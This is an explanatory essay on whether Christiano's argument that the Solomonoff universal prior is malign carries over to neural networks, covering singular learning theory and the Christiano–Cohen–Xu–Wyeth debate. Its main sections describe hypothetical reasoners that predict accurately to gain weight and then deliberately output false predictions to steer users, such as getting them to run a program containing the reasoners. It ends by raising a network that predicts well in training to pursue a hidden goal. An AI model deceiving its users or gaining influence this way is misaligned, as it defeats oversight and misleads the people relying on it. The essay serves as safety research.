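# Whether the argument that the universal prior is malign applies to neural networks

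## Universal priors, neural network posteriors and the learning coefficient

The universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of data. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as an ideal method of prediction. It gives a sequence more probability when more short computer programs produce it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that much of this probability belongs to programs containing goal-directed reasoners, who predict well and then falsify selected predictions to gain influence. A neural network also learns from data, but it has a fixed number of parameters. In the Bayesian theory of such networks, a geometric quantity called the learning coefficient plays much of the role that program length plays in Solomonoff's prior. Nobody seems to have proved whether any version of Christiano's argument holds for neural networks, and the dispute is hard to follow without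 knowing how each prior assigns probability.

### The universal prior

Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, the probabilities a learner gives to its hypotheses before seeing any data. Each observation raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others, and the result is the posterior. A learner who knows only that some computation produces a sequence of bits needs a prior over all computations, and Solomonoff proposed one.

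The construction uses an idealised computer, the monotone Turing machine, which reads its input from left to right and writes output that it can never erase. Some of these machines are universal: if the input begins with a description of another machine T, a universal machine U treats the rest of the input exactly as T would. Now fill the input of U with the results of fair coin flips. The universal prior M(z) is the probability that the output begins with the string z. A program p of ℓ(p) bits turns up at the front of the input with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so, in the form that Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, use,

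M(z) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print z, and each program ends at the last bit U has read when it finishes z. The predicted probability that a 1 follows z is then M(z1)/M(z).

The Kolmogorov complexity K(z) of a string z is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs z on the chosen machine. That program contributes 2^(−K(z)) to the sum, and a program ten bits longer contributes about a thousandth as much. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near a million, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. The definition extends to sources of data. If μ is a computable probability distribution over sequences, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ.

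Most of what is provable about M rests on one property, dominance. Let T be any monotone machine, ⟨T⟩ its description in bits, and P_T(z) the probability that T prints z when its input is random. Then for every string z

M(z) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(⟨T⟩)) P_T(z).

The inequality holds because, with probability 2^(−ℓ(⟨T⟩)), the coin flips spell out the description of T, after which U prints whatever T would have printed. If T has a description of 100 bits, M assigns every string, however long, at least 2^(−100) times the probability that T assigns it. The inequality doesn't depend on what T computes on the way to its output, so it holds for a machine that simulates a civilisation as well as for one that models the weather. Christiano's argument relies on this generality.

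Dominance also yields the standard guarantee of accuracy. Suppose that a computable source μ generates the data. At each step, compare the probabilities that M and μ give to the next bit, square the differences, add them over the two possible bits and take the expectation under μ. The total over all steps, out to infinity, is at most K(μ) log 2, up to an additive constant that depends on the choice of U. (Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.)

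Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the steps of the proof. The squared error at each step is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence at that step, which is the expected log loss of M minus that of μ. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. The divergences at successive steps add up to the divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences. Dominance caps that divergence at minus the logarithm of μ's prior weight, which is K(μ) log 2 when the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the cap is about 693, even for an infinitely long sequence. Because the total is finite over infinitely many steps, the predictions must converge to those of μ, but the bound doesn't determine at which steps the errors occur.

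### What the guarantee justifies

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, accepts this mathematics but doubts most of the lessons others draw from it. One difficulty, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that no computable predictor eventually gets every computable sequence right, so none is universal. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never converges on it. M escapes the argument only because no program computes its predictions. A program can approach them in the limit, but nobody running it can tell whether the latest approximation is better than the one before.

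The choice of U is also a problem. Two universal machines can simulate each other, so switching between them changes M by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, the ratio between its probabilities under two universal machines can be anything, depending on the machines chosen.

His point about simplicity bears more directly on neural networks. If any list of predictors is mixed with positive weights w(i), the mixture's total log loss on every sequence exceeds that of the i-th predictor by at most −log w(i), however the weights were chosen. Simple predictors do not need more weight than the others for this to hold. Sterkenburg therefore attributes the success of Solomonoff's method to dominance and sees no clear role for Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler hypotheses deserve preference. That seems right about long-run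 convergence, but the weights still determine the size of each bound and which of several equally accurate programs holds most of the posterior. Program length therefore matters when asking which program's predictions M will follow.

Sterkenburg extends the doubt to attempts to explain deep learning through Solomonoff induction. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported that small networks with random weights compute compressible functions far more often than complicated ones, and noted a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg replies that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to M under some choice of U and some finite cut-off, so the resemblance explains little. He says the useful task is to find out which restrictive assumptions a given learner makes. If he is right, the argument that M is malign does not automatically apply to neural networks either. A neural network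 is a computable learner, so it cannot dominate all computable sources, and one has to examine its prior to find out what it contains.

### A neural network as a Bayesian learner

A network computes a function of an input x that depends on a list of d numbers, its parameters w. To treat it as a Bayesian learner, read its output as a probability p(y | x, w) for each possible answer y, and put a prior density φ(w) on the space W of parameters, for instance a Gaussian centred on zero. After n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w) times the probability that w gives to all the observed answers. The constant that makes the posterior integrate to one is the evidence,

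Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw,

where Lₙ(w) is the average log loss of w on the examples, the same quantity that engineers minimise when they train a classifier or a language model. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ.

The integral can also run over a single region of W. The ratio of two such integrals is the posterior odds between the regions, so the region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. A difference of 7 in free energy means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

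Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician whose singular learning theory covers models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, worked out how the free energy grows with the amount of data:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here w₀ is a parameter with the lowest expected loss on the source of the data, and Lₙ(w₀) is its average loss on the examples seen. The positive number λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m, at least 1, is its multiplicity. The last term is random but stays bounded in probability as n grows. The leading term is the misfit that remains even at the best parameter, and λ log n is added because good parameters must be located among many bad ones.

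To compare this with Solomonoff's guarantee, suppose the Bayesian network predicts the answers one after another, updating after each. The product of the probabilities it assigns to the answers is Zₙ, so its total log loss is exactly Fₙ. It therefore loses about λ log n more than a forecaster who knew w₀ from the start, and this gap keeps growing with n. Solomonoff's predictor loses at most a constant more than a forecaster who knew μ, namely K(μ) log 2 plus a constant that depends on the machine. The bounds differ because the universal prior gives each program positive weight, while a prior spread over a continuous space gives any single point zero weight, so the network's extra loss grows as the data determine more digits of w.

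### Why flat regions hold more of the posterior

Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess expected loss of w over the best parameter w₀, where L is the expected loss. (K of a string or a source still means a program length.) The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to one where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to zero where K(w) is well above it. Apart from the unavoidable misfit, the evidence is therefore roughly V(1/n), where V(t) is the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < t. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) states that V(t) is proportional to t^λ (−log t)^(m−1) for small t. Setting t = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives the terms λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

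Three small cases show what this means. Let every parameter lie between −1 and 1 with a uniform prior.

If K(w) = w², then K(w) < t exactly when w lies between −√t and √t. This interval has length 2√t out of a total of 2, so V(t) = t^(1/2). The learning coefficient is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 1.

The valley K(w) = w⁴ has a flatter floor. K(w) stays below t when w is within t^(1/4) of zero, so V(t) = t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At t = 0.0001, V(t) is 1% of the prior for the quadratic valley and 10% for the quartic. The integrals are close to these fractions. At n = 10,000, the average of exp(−nw²) over the interval is about 0.0089, and that of exp(−nw⁴) is about 0.091. Both valleys have a perfect solution at w = 0, but the flatter one has about ten times the evidence at this sample size and would have about a hundred times with a hundred million examples.

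The case K = w₁²w₂² is the smallest one that resembles a neural network. Consider a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, while the true answer does not depend on the input at all. With Gaussian noise, the excess loss is a constant times w₁²w₂², and it vanishes whenever either weight is zero. The perfect solutions form a cross, the two axes of the square. By symmetry one can work in the quarter where both weights are positive. Write s = √t. The condition is w₁w₂ < s. For w₁ below s, every w₂ qualifies, which gives an area of s. For w₁ between s and 1, w₂ must stay below s/w₁, and integrating s/w₁ from s to 1 gives s log(1/s). Together

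V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)).

For small t the logarithm is much larger than the 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the centre of the cross, where the two lines of solutions meet and the loss is flat in more directions than elsewhere on the arms.

For comparison, K = w₁² + w₂² is a bowl with a single lowest point. The set K < t is a disc of radius √t and area πt, in a square of area 4, so λ = 1.

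| Excess loss K | λ | m | Share of prior with K < 10⁻⁴ | Share of prior with K < 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.00000079% |

The cross and the bowl both have two parameters, but at the tighter tolerance the cross keeps about 130,000 times as much of the prior.

Watanabe's general formula reproduces these values. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that turns any analytic K into a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) … near its zeros and introduces a volume factor u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) …. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and all patches of the new space, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it in one patch. For w⁴, k is 2 and h is 0, which gives λ = 1/4. For w₁²w₂², both coordinates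 give 1/2, so they tie and m = 2. When K is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the coefficients add, so the bowl has λ = 1/2 + 1/2.

### The local learning coefficient

When the bowl curves in all d directions, the set K < t is a distorted d-dimensional ball with radius proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Statisticians call a model regular when different parameters always give different predictions and every small parameter change affects the predictions to first order. In a regular model, the learning coefficient is half the parameter count, and the free energy formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty of (d/2) log n for model size. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) recovers the criterion in this way as a special case.

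Neural networks are not regular. A hidden unit of the common ReLU type outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Such symmetries exist everywhere in the parameter space and would be of little interest alone. Other flat directions exist only at particular solutions. For example, a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero can have any incoming weights, so a solution that leaves units unused is flatter than one that uses them all. The learning coefficient of a network can therefore be far below d/2, and it varies between solutions.

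To compare solutions, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts the volume calculation to a small ball around one chosen minimum w*. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the exponent with which the volume of nearly-as-good parameters in that ball shrinks as the error tolerance is reduced. Equivalently, once the error is already small, λ(w*) is the number of further bits needed to specify the parameters well enough to halve it. The quadratic valley takes half a bit per halving and the quartic valley a quarter. Unlike older measures of flatness based on curvature, λ(w*) does not change under smooth changes of coordinates. The free energy of the ball obeys Watanabe's formula with λ(w*) in place of λ, provided that no equally good parameter in the ball is flatter than w*.

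Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has done much to bring singular learning theory to AI safety, explains what follows from this in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss looks like a sum of ten squares near one solution, and like a sum of eight squares with two directions left free near another, the local learning coefficients are 5 and 4. When both solutions fit equally well, the formula gives odds proportional to n in favour of the flatter one. If the ten-square solution instead has an expected loss lower by 0.001 per example, it has an advantage of 0.001n from accuracy and an extra penalty of log n from its higher coefficient. Ignoring bounded terms, these are equal at roughly n = 9,100. The posterior favours the flatter, slightly worse solution below that n and the more accurate one above it. With enough data, any fixed advantage in expected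 loss outweighs the difference in flatness, however large that difference is.

Nobody can compute λ(w*) by hand for real networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. They sample parameters near w* using a random walk biased towards low loss and towards w*, and measure how far the average loss exceeds the loss at w*. Multiplying this difference by n/log n gives the estimate. The estimates were close to the theoretical values in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, with up to 100 million parameters. In ordinary architectures the true values are unknown, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparing estimates made under the same conditions.

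### Conditions on the formula

Watanabe's expansion is a theorem, but its conditions matter when it is applied to large trained networks. Troiani and Murfet list them in full. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The log probabilities must be analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every point. The parameter space must be closed and bounded, and the prior must put weight on parameters arbitrarily close to optimal. A further condition, relatively finite variance, implies that all the best parameters make the same predictions. It holds automatically when some parameter setting reproduces the data source exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. Networks with ReLU units also violate the analyticity condition, because those units have a kink at zero.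 However, Lau and colleagues describe the conditions as sufficient for many of the results but not strictly necessary.

The theorem's independence condition separates it from Solomonoff's setting more than its other conditions do. The error bound for M holds for any computable source, including one whose behaviour at step one million depends on everything that came before. Watanabe's formula assumes independent draws from the same distribution, and λ depends on that distribution, the model and the prior.

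Another limitation is that the theorem fixes the number of parameters and lets the number of examples go to infinity, but many networks have more parameters than examples. Wang and Yang name this as an obstacle to applying the classical results to such models. They prove bounds that depend on λ and hold at finite sample sizes, including for ReLU networks, but these bounds limit the average loss under the posterior and don't show where in parameter space the posterior concentrates. Murfet says in the interview that the terms the expansion omits could make a prediction about which solution the posterior favors wrong, so experiments have to check it. He also says the step from Bayesian updating to training by gradient descent is unproved.

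### Length and volume

M weights discrete programs by length, and each extra bit halves a program's weight however much data follow. A network's prior is spread over a continuum of parameters, and the volume of the region that fits to within about 1/n decides between equally accurate solutions. By the leading term of Watanabe's formula, a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient shifts the odds by a factor of n. That is equivalent to log₂ n bits of program length, or about 20 bits after a million examples and 40 after a trillion. The volume also depends on the training distribution, because K(w) is an average over it, whereas a program's length doesn't depend on the data.

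A function that occupies a large volume of parameter space need not have a short program. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, where the model computes the identity, the excess loss is quadratic and λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, where it computes the lookup table, the excess loss is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. When both functions fit equally well, the posterior favours the one with the smaller coefficient, which here is the lookup table, despite its enormous Kolmogorov complexity. Lau and colleagues admit that the example is contrived. They suggest that parameters in a real network behave more like source code than like a weight that mixes two fixed functions, and that low learning coefficients might then track short programs. That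 remains a conjecture, though Troiani and Murfet have proved a one-sided inequality between M and the evidence of computable models.

A program that contains a reasoner with goals may well be short. But we can't infer from the program's length how much volume such a reasoner takes up in a given network's parameter space, or whether the network has the capacity to implement one at all.

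## The argument that the universal prior is malign

Paul Christiano published the argument in 2016. Vlad Mikulik restated its logic in 2018, and Mark Xu explained it at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), with worked examples and replies to critics. None of them proves it. The argument compares the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and people who know the subject well still disagree about which programs are shorter.

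### From a short program to a deliberate error

Christiano imagines an AI with a camera. Its designers record the bits from the camera, condition M on them and use the resulting predictions to make economically significant decisions. The intended hypothesis is a program that fits the record by simulating our universe and reading off what the camera sees. This program may be rather long, because a camera is not a natural object from the standpoint of physics. Even if the laws of physics are short, the program must pick out one planet and one device on it, follow the device as it moves, and describe how it turns light into bits.

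The malign hypothesis computes a different universe. M does not penalise running time, so a short program can run a simple world for an immense number of steps. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four states can implement physics rich enough for life. If life appears in such a world, some of it will probably have goals, and the beings that expand most will eventually control most of that world.

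These reasoners study their physics and find that a short program in some language generates their world, so their behaviour affects M for anyone who defines M with that language. If someone in another universe bases decisions on M, a civilisation that controls part of M has some control over those decisions. Christiano's argument does not require most civilisations to care about influencing such decisions. If one in a thousand does, the hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits.

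A program that computes a world must also have a rule for reading bits out of it, such as "report the state of this cell every thousand steps". The inhabitants cannot see the rule, but they can work out which rules are simplest and put their messages in many of the places those rules would read. Most simple rules, however, start reading long before any life exists. A reader of Mikulik's post suggested a rule that waits for a short trigger pattern unlikely to occur by accident, which would give the inhabitants as much time as they like. The intended hypothesis also has to specify when to start reading, since the camera didn't exist for most of history.

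The reasoners then simulate other universes, find the data that important users of M will feed into it, and output a copy. As long as they continue the data accurately, their program keeps its share of the posterior while less accurate programs lose theirs. When they want to influence a prediction, they output a false continuation. Xu's example is a user who asks M which computer program to write and run next. A well-chosen false answer could get the user to run a program that contains the reasoners.

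According to Xu, a program that predicts correctly and then errs need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. It would be longer if the error were part of the program, but the program here contains only the physics of a simulated universe and a rule for reading predictions from it. The universe's inhabitants think of the plan to deceive later.

Xu compares the detour through another universe to an invented programming language, python^10, which ignores any letter outside quotation marks unless it appears ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in python^10 is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put the rest in quotation marks as ordinary Python. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, its shortest programs would bypass them.

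Mikulik reduces the argument to the premise that, for some strings, a machine simulating a reasoner who decides to output the string is easier to specify than the machine we would naturally consider its source. For those strings, reasoners supply most of the prior probability. Alien civilisations are only one way to make the premise true. Mikulik finds it very plausible that some strings are affected but doubts that most are.

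### A ledger in bits

Until the reasoners deviate, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the posterior odds between them depend only on how many bits each requires. An entry that holds for only a fraction f of the reasoners adds log₂(1/f) bits. The numbers in this ledger are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of the universe computed | 200 | 120 |
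| Where and when to read the data | 250 | 100 |
| How to turn what is there into bits | 50 | 30 |
| Share of reasoners who attempt this, 1 in 1,000 | – | 10 |
| This predictor, out of a trillion they target equally | – | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 300 |

With these numbers the malign hypothesis leads by 200 bits, or odds of about 10^60 to 1. Most of the entries can change a lot without reversing that. If only one civilisation in a billion made the attempt, the malign total would rise to 320 bits. If reading the reasoners' message took as many bits as reading the camera, the total would be 470 bits, and the malign hypothesis would still lead by 30.

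The outcome depends on the entry for choosing this predictor, which is 40 bits. The malign hypothesis leads if that entry is below 240. Suppose instead that the reasoners had no idea which predictors mattered and copied data streams at random, each with the probability that its intended hypothesis gives it. They would choose this camera with probability 2^(−500), so the entry would be 500 and the malign hypothesis would trail by 260 bits.

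The argument therefore depends on why the reasoners need so few bits to choose the camera. The program for the intended hypothesis has to contain directions to the camera, and the camera's importance doesn't shorten them. As Christiano put it in the discussion of Mikulik's post, a camera that a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth. The malign program contains no such directions because its inhabitants find the camera themselves, by simulating other worlds and looking for places where somebody acts on M. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, they save about 50 bits by spreading their effort over those strings alone.

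They can also save bits by choosing among versions of M, since each universal machine U defines its own. Reasoners whose physics has a short description on one machine can ignore people who use a different machine, on which the reasoners would have little weight. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough, which saves 10 more. Participants in the debate call this kind of saving the anthropic update.

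Christiano also gives a more general version. Let q be the distribution of all sequences that people feed into M when they make important decisions. On data drawn from q, no other distribution has a better expected log score than q. Reasoners who output samples from q therefore gain weight on average as the data accumulate, and he thinks they plausibly start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior. This result is an average over all important uses of M, so it doesn't establish how the reasoners do on any particular camera.

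Xu tries to estimate the malign column using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Programmers who compete to write short code have fitted its rules into 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest program, which a friend told him contains about 4 bytes of information, and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 for a reading rule. He rounds the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He says the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes.

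The starting pattern seems the weakest of these figures, because Xu has no example of a pattern that small from which life develops. The comparison with a million bytes also favours his conclusion too much, because that figure is the size of the raw observations. The reasoners compete with the shortest program that generates those observations, which could be far smaller. One reviewer of Xu's post asked for a count, which verbal arguments tend to leave out, of how many universes full of reasoners and how many users of M there are below a given program length.

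### Can reasoners control an output they cannot see?

Michael Cohen, who debated the point with Christiano at length, denies that malign programs make up the bulk of M. He pictures a machine that computes a world on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The machine can never read the output tape back, so nothing written there leaves a trace in the world. For every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0. A small machine might have 80 combinations of internal state and tape readings, and for each of them it could write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and the world's inhabitants can't guess which one holds better than chance, however intelligent they are.

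Christiano answers that the symmetry between 0 and 1 also halves the weight of the intended hypothesis, so it cancels. The inhabitants don't need to be confident about the reading rule either. Only programs that happen to read the place they chose will count, and the rarity of such programs lowers the inhabitants' total weight. The argument then depends on whether rules that read a deliberate signal have more weight than rules that read one particular camera. A rule for the camera needs many extra instructions, because it must find magnetised spots on a hard drive that is moving through space with its planet. The inhabitants can write their message in star-sized clumps of matter or in the most energetic events in their universe. Christiano thinks this gives them an overwhelming advantage, although he admits that they are harder to point to because they appear later in history and in a busier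 world.

Christiano's argument seems stronger than Cohen's. Cohen's symmetry argument shows that controlling the output takes bits, but specifying the camera's rule also takes bits, and the argument doesn't show which takes more. Cohen later withdrew the claim of total ignorance. He accepted that writing a string somewhere in the world makes it more likely to appear in the output, but still held that this control would be very slight.

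He also doubts that the inhabitants would have a motive. If they thought somebody was running their world for its predictions, they would regard a deliberate error as suicide. Christiano replies that nobody runs these programs. M is a mathematical object that someone elsewhere reasons about, so a failed prediction doesn't end anything for the people inside it. But Christiano acknowledges that the inhabitants then have a motive only if what they do is correlated closely enough with what the distant user concludes about M. If no civilisation acts on a correlation of that kind, he says, the whole argument fails.

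A related dispute is over how much of its resources a civilisation would devote to influencing M. Cohen objects that if influence over M made up 1% of what a civilisation values, it would not choose at random to act, one time in a hundred, as if nothing else mattered. Christiano says the attempt can be made with almost no resources. If the malign hypothesis outweighs the intended one by 1,000 to 1, it holds 99.9% of the posterior. If the reasoners make the attempt with probability one half, it still holds 99.8%, and they use half the resources in expectation. This works only if the malign hypothesis already has a large lead, so it cannot be used to show that the lead exists.

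### A direct search for important predictors

Cohen's most serious objection is that a program could make the anthropic update without any reasoners. It would search through possible worlds for data streams that feed important decisions and output those, with nobody inside who could later deviate from them. Such a program saves as many bits on specifying the camera's location as the malign hypothesis does, so the remaining question is whether it takes fewer bits to describe the search directly or to describe a world whose inhabitants will carry it out. Cohen gave his estimates as ranges, which are his 50% intervals for what he would estimate after an hour of careful thought.

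| What the program must specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not begun before they appear | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with reasoners | 96 | |
| Direct search without reasoners | 30 | 18–100 |

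The harmless program leads by 66 bits on these estimates. During the discussion, Cohen lowered the estimate for the channel to 25 bits, which reduces the lead to 51 bits.

Christiano disputed several entries. The two decisions together account for 20 bits, which implies that only one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. He found that surprisingly low but not indefensible. He objected more strongly that Cohen let the harmless program search whole worlds for a pattern but did not let the malign one do so. A malign program could search for signals that reasoners have built to be found, and the reasoners can choose whichever kind of signal is easiest to describe. Christiano thought "an important predictor" would almost certainly take longer to specify than such a signal. Cohen initially guessed that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits, and the exchange ended without agreement.

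Readers of Mikulik's post had reached the same impasse. One argued that if a string is far more useful to predict than its complexity would suggest, there must be a simple reason, and that reason should itself provide a short way to generate the string. Christiano did not accept that importance is so easy to specify, but he agreed that the outcome depends entirely on the additive constants. Nobody knows how to measure these constants, and a disagreement of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15. The claim that malign programs dominate M is therefore a conjecture that its critics have not refuted.

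### Whether it would matter

The amount of computation required may deter reasoners, even though M ignores it, because they would have to simulate many universes in detail on computers they could use for things they value directly. Xu answers that the computation needed is largely fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large, and that a universe with plenty of computing power can simulate simpler ones using little of it. Christiano thinks the hardest part is reproducing a particular history exactly. If predicting a data stream well requires this, the computation needed could be so great that M is benign once conditioned on real data.

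Reasoners with opposed goals might also push the predictions in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Xu thinks one civilisation will often have most of the influence, because weight falls exponentially with program length. If a hundred civilisations are evenly matched, each could act with a probability of 1%, so that each expects a hundredth of the gains without competing. Christiano adds that if the rewards for manipulating M are low because so many are already doing it, then manipulators already hold most of the weight, so the prior is still malign.

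It is less clear that there is anybody to manipulate. Mikulik doubts that reasoners would put much effort into influencing M if hardly anyone acts on it in its true form. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), points out that M is uncomputable, so reasoners inside a program cannot, strictly speaking, simulate anyone who uses it. Xu considers a version of this worry in which every civilisation concludes that M is unsafe, so none uses it and there is nothing to gain by influencing it. He also suggests that users could make their choice of U depend on fine historical details. Reasoners who couldn't predict the choice would lose the saving that comes from targeting one version of M.

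Some people accept the argument but think it has little practical importance. Charlie Steiner stated this position in the title of a 2022 post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Another, commenting on Xu's post, says that the malignity of M is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it arises when a predictor is far weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and designers have other reasons to avoid that situation. Xu also grants that M may be irrelevant in practice because it is so hard to compute.

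### Simulators and an inductor without a body

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. Suppose a predictor can reason about its own situation and concludes that simulators produce most inputs like its own. It will then predict whatever it expects the simulators to show it next, even if no program in its prior computes the simulators' universe. This can be called the simulation-belief version of the argument, and Christiano's original the simulated-world version. One critic of both replied that Matolcsi had found the right generalisation, and that dropping the original's claims about complexity loses nothing because nobody had turned them into rigorous mathematics. However, the simulation-belief version requires a predictor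 that forms beliefs about its own origin, whereas the original requires only that M contain the right programs.

A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a predictor with good reason to think it is in a simulation has not obviously been attacked. Someone who thinks aliens have probably created copies of him who are about to see something strange is rational to take the possibility seriously. Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument on similar grounds. He assumed that M represents correct reasoning, so if M gives weight to interfering simulators, we should too. He partly gives up this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025).

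Wyeth calls the universe where somebody uses M Predictoria, and the universe that wants to influence it Adversaria. Adversaria simulates Predictoria from the viewpoint of important decision makers and interferes just after they decide. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who supposes for simplicity that both universes have the same laws of physics, P. The intended hypothesis then has length

K(P) + K(starting conditions of Predictoria | P) + K(pointer to the predictor),

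and the malign one has length

K(P) + K(starting conditions of Adversaria | P) + K(pointer to a simulation),

where K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b. The laws cancel and the two sets of starting conditions may be about equally simple, so the pointers decide. Wei Dai argues that a trillion simulations would overwhelm the one original. Their number alone can't have that effect, because singling out one of a trillion simulations costs about 40 bits, and that cancels the gain from having a trillion of them. A larger number helps only if it makes short pointers more likely to land on a simulation.

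An asymmetry between the pointers changed Wyeth's mind. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is calculating its predictions. Under M, the data might come from the middle of a star or from a cloud of dust, so the intended hypothesis must use bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to something that thinks. Adversaria simulates only decision makers, so a pointer to one of its simulations can omit most of these bits. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but M does not incorporate that fact. Wyeth concludes that the low probability M gives to being "inside a robot" is a mistake that Adversaria could exploit.

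Vanessa Kosoy gave a similar diagnosis in a review of Xu's post. She calls the part of a hypothesis that connects the world to the predictor's inputs its bridge rules, and says malign hypotheses gain their advantage because their bridge rules take fewer bits to specify. In the invented tally, bridge rules correspond to the 300 bits for finding and decoding the camera. An inductor that assumed its own physical existence could reduce the number of bits the intended hypothesis needs for its bridge rules, giving it some of the same advantage.

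Wyeth does not know whether the discount is large enough to offset the complexity of Adversaria's physics, and he lists other conditions the argument requires. Adversaria must be computationally simple. Intelligence must evolve there, because a program that specified it outright could use the same specification to point directly at the predictor. It probably has to evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long, although Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematical universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They need enough computing power for their simulations, and they may have to coordinate with rival manipulators they can hardly model. Predictoria must be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria.

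Even if all of this holds, Wyeth doesn't think Adversaria starts with a large advantage, and he expects it to lose weight over time. Moments worth interfering with have short descriptions, which are limited in number, so such moments eventually become rare. As they pass without interference, Predictoria learns that it is not in that kind of simulation. But it learns this slowly, and fear of interference could affect decisions for many years. Wei Dai disputes even the slow decline, because simulators can abandon a run after interfering and start again from an untouched copy of Predictoria's latest state. Commenters on Wyeth's post also disagreed about whether the bound on M's total error rules out a few well-timed false predictions.

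Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks M is probably not malign in practice. He adds that a robot in our universe could not run Solomonoff induction and would have to use an approximation. He leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations.

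## The view that bounded learners inherit the problem

Wyeth left open whether Christiano's argument applies to learners that only approximate Solomonoff induction. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks it does, and in her review of Xu's post she counts neural networks among the learners at risk. She says the argument needs only a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own inputs, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilisation simple universes contain. She thinks every powerful learner needs the simplicity bias, and that it is dangerous to rely on a learner being too weak for such reasoning, because the protection disappears as learners improve.

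Part of the disagreement about networks comes from the word "malign", which covers three different possibilities.

### Three versions of the argument

Two of the three versions are Christiano's simulated-world version and the simulation-belief version from *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, applied to a neural network. In the third, the learned-goal version, the network itself has acquired a goal and predicts well in training to further it.

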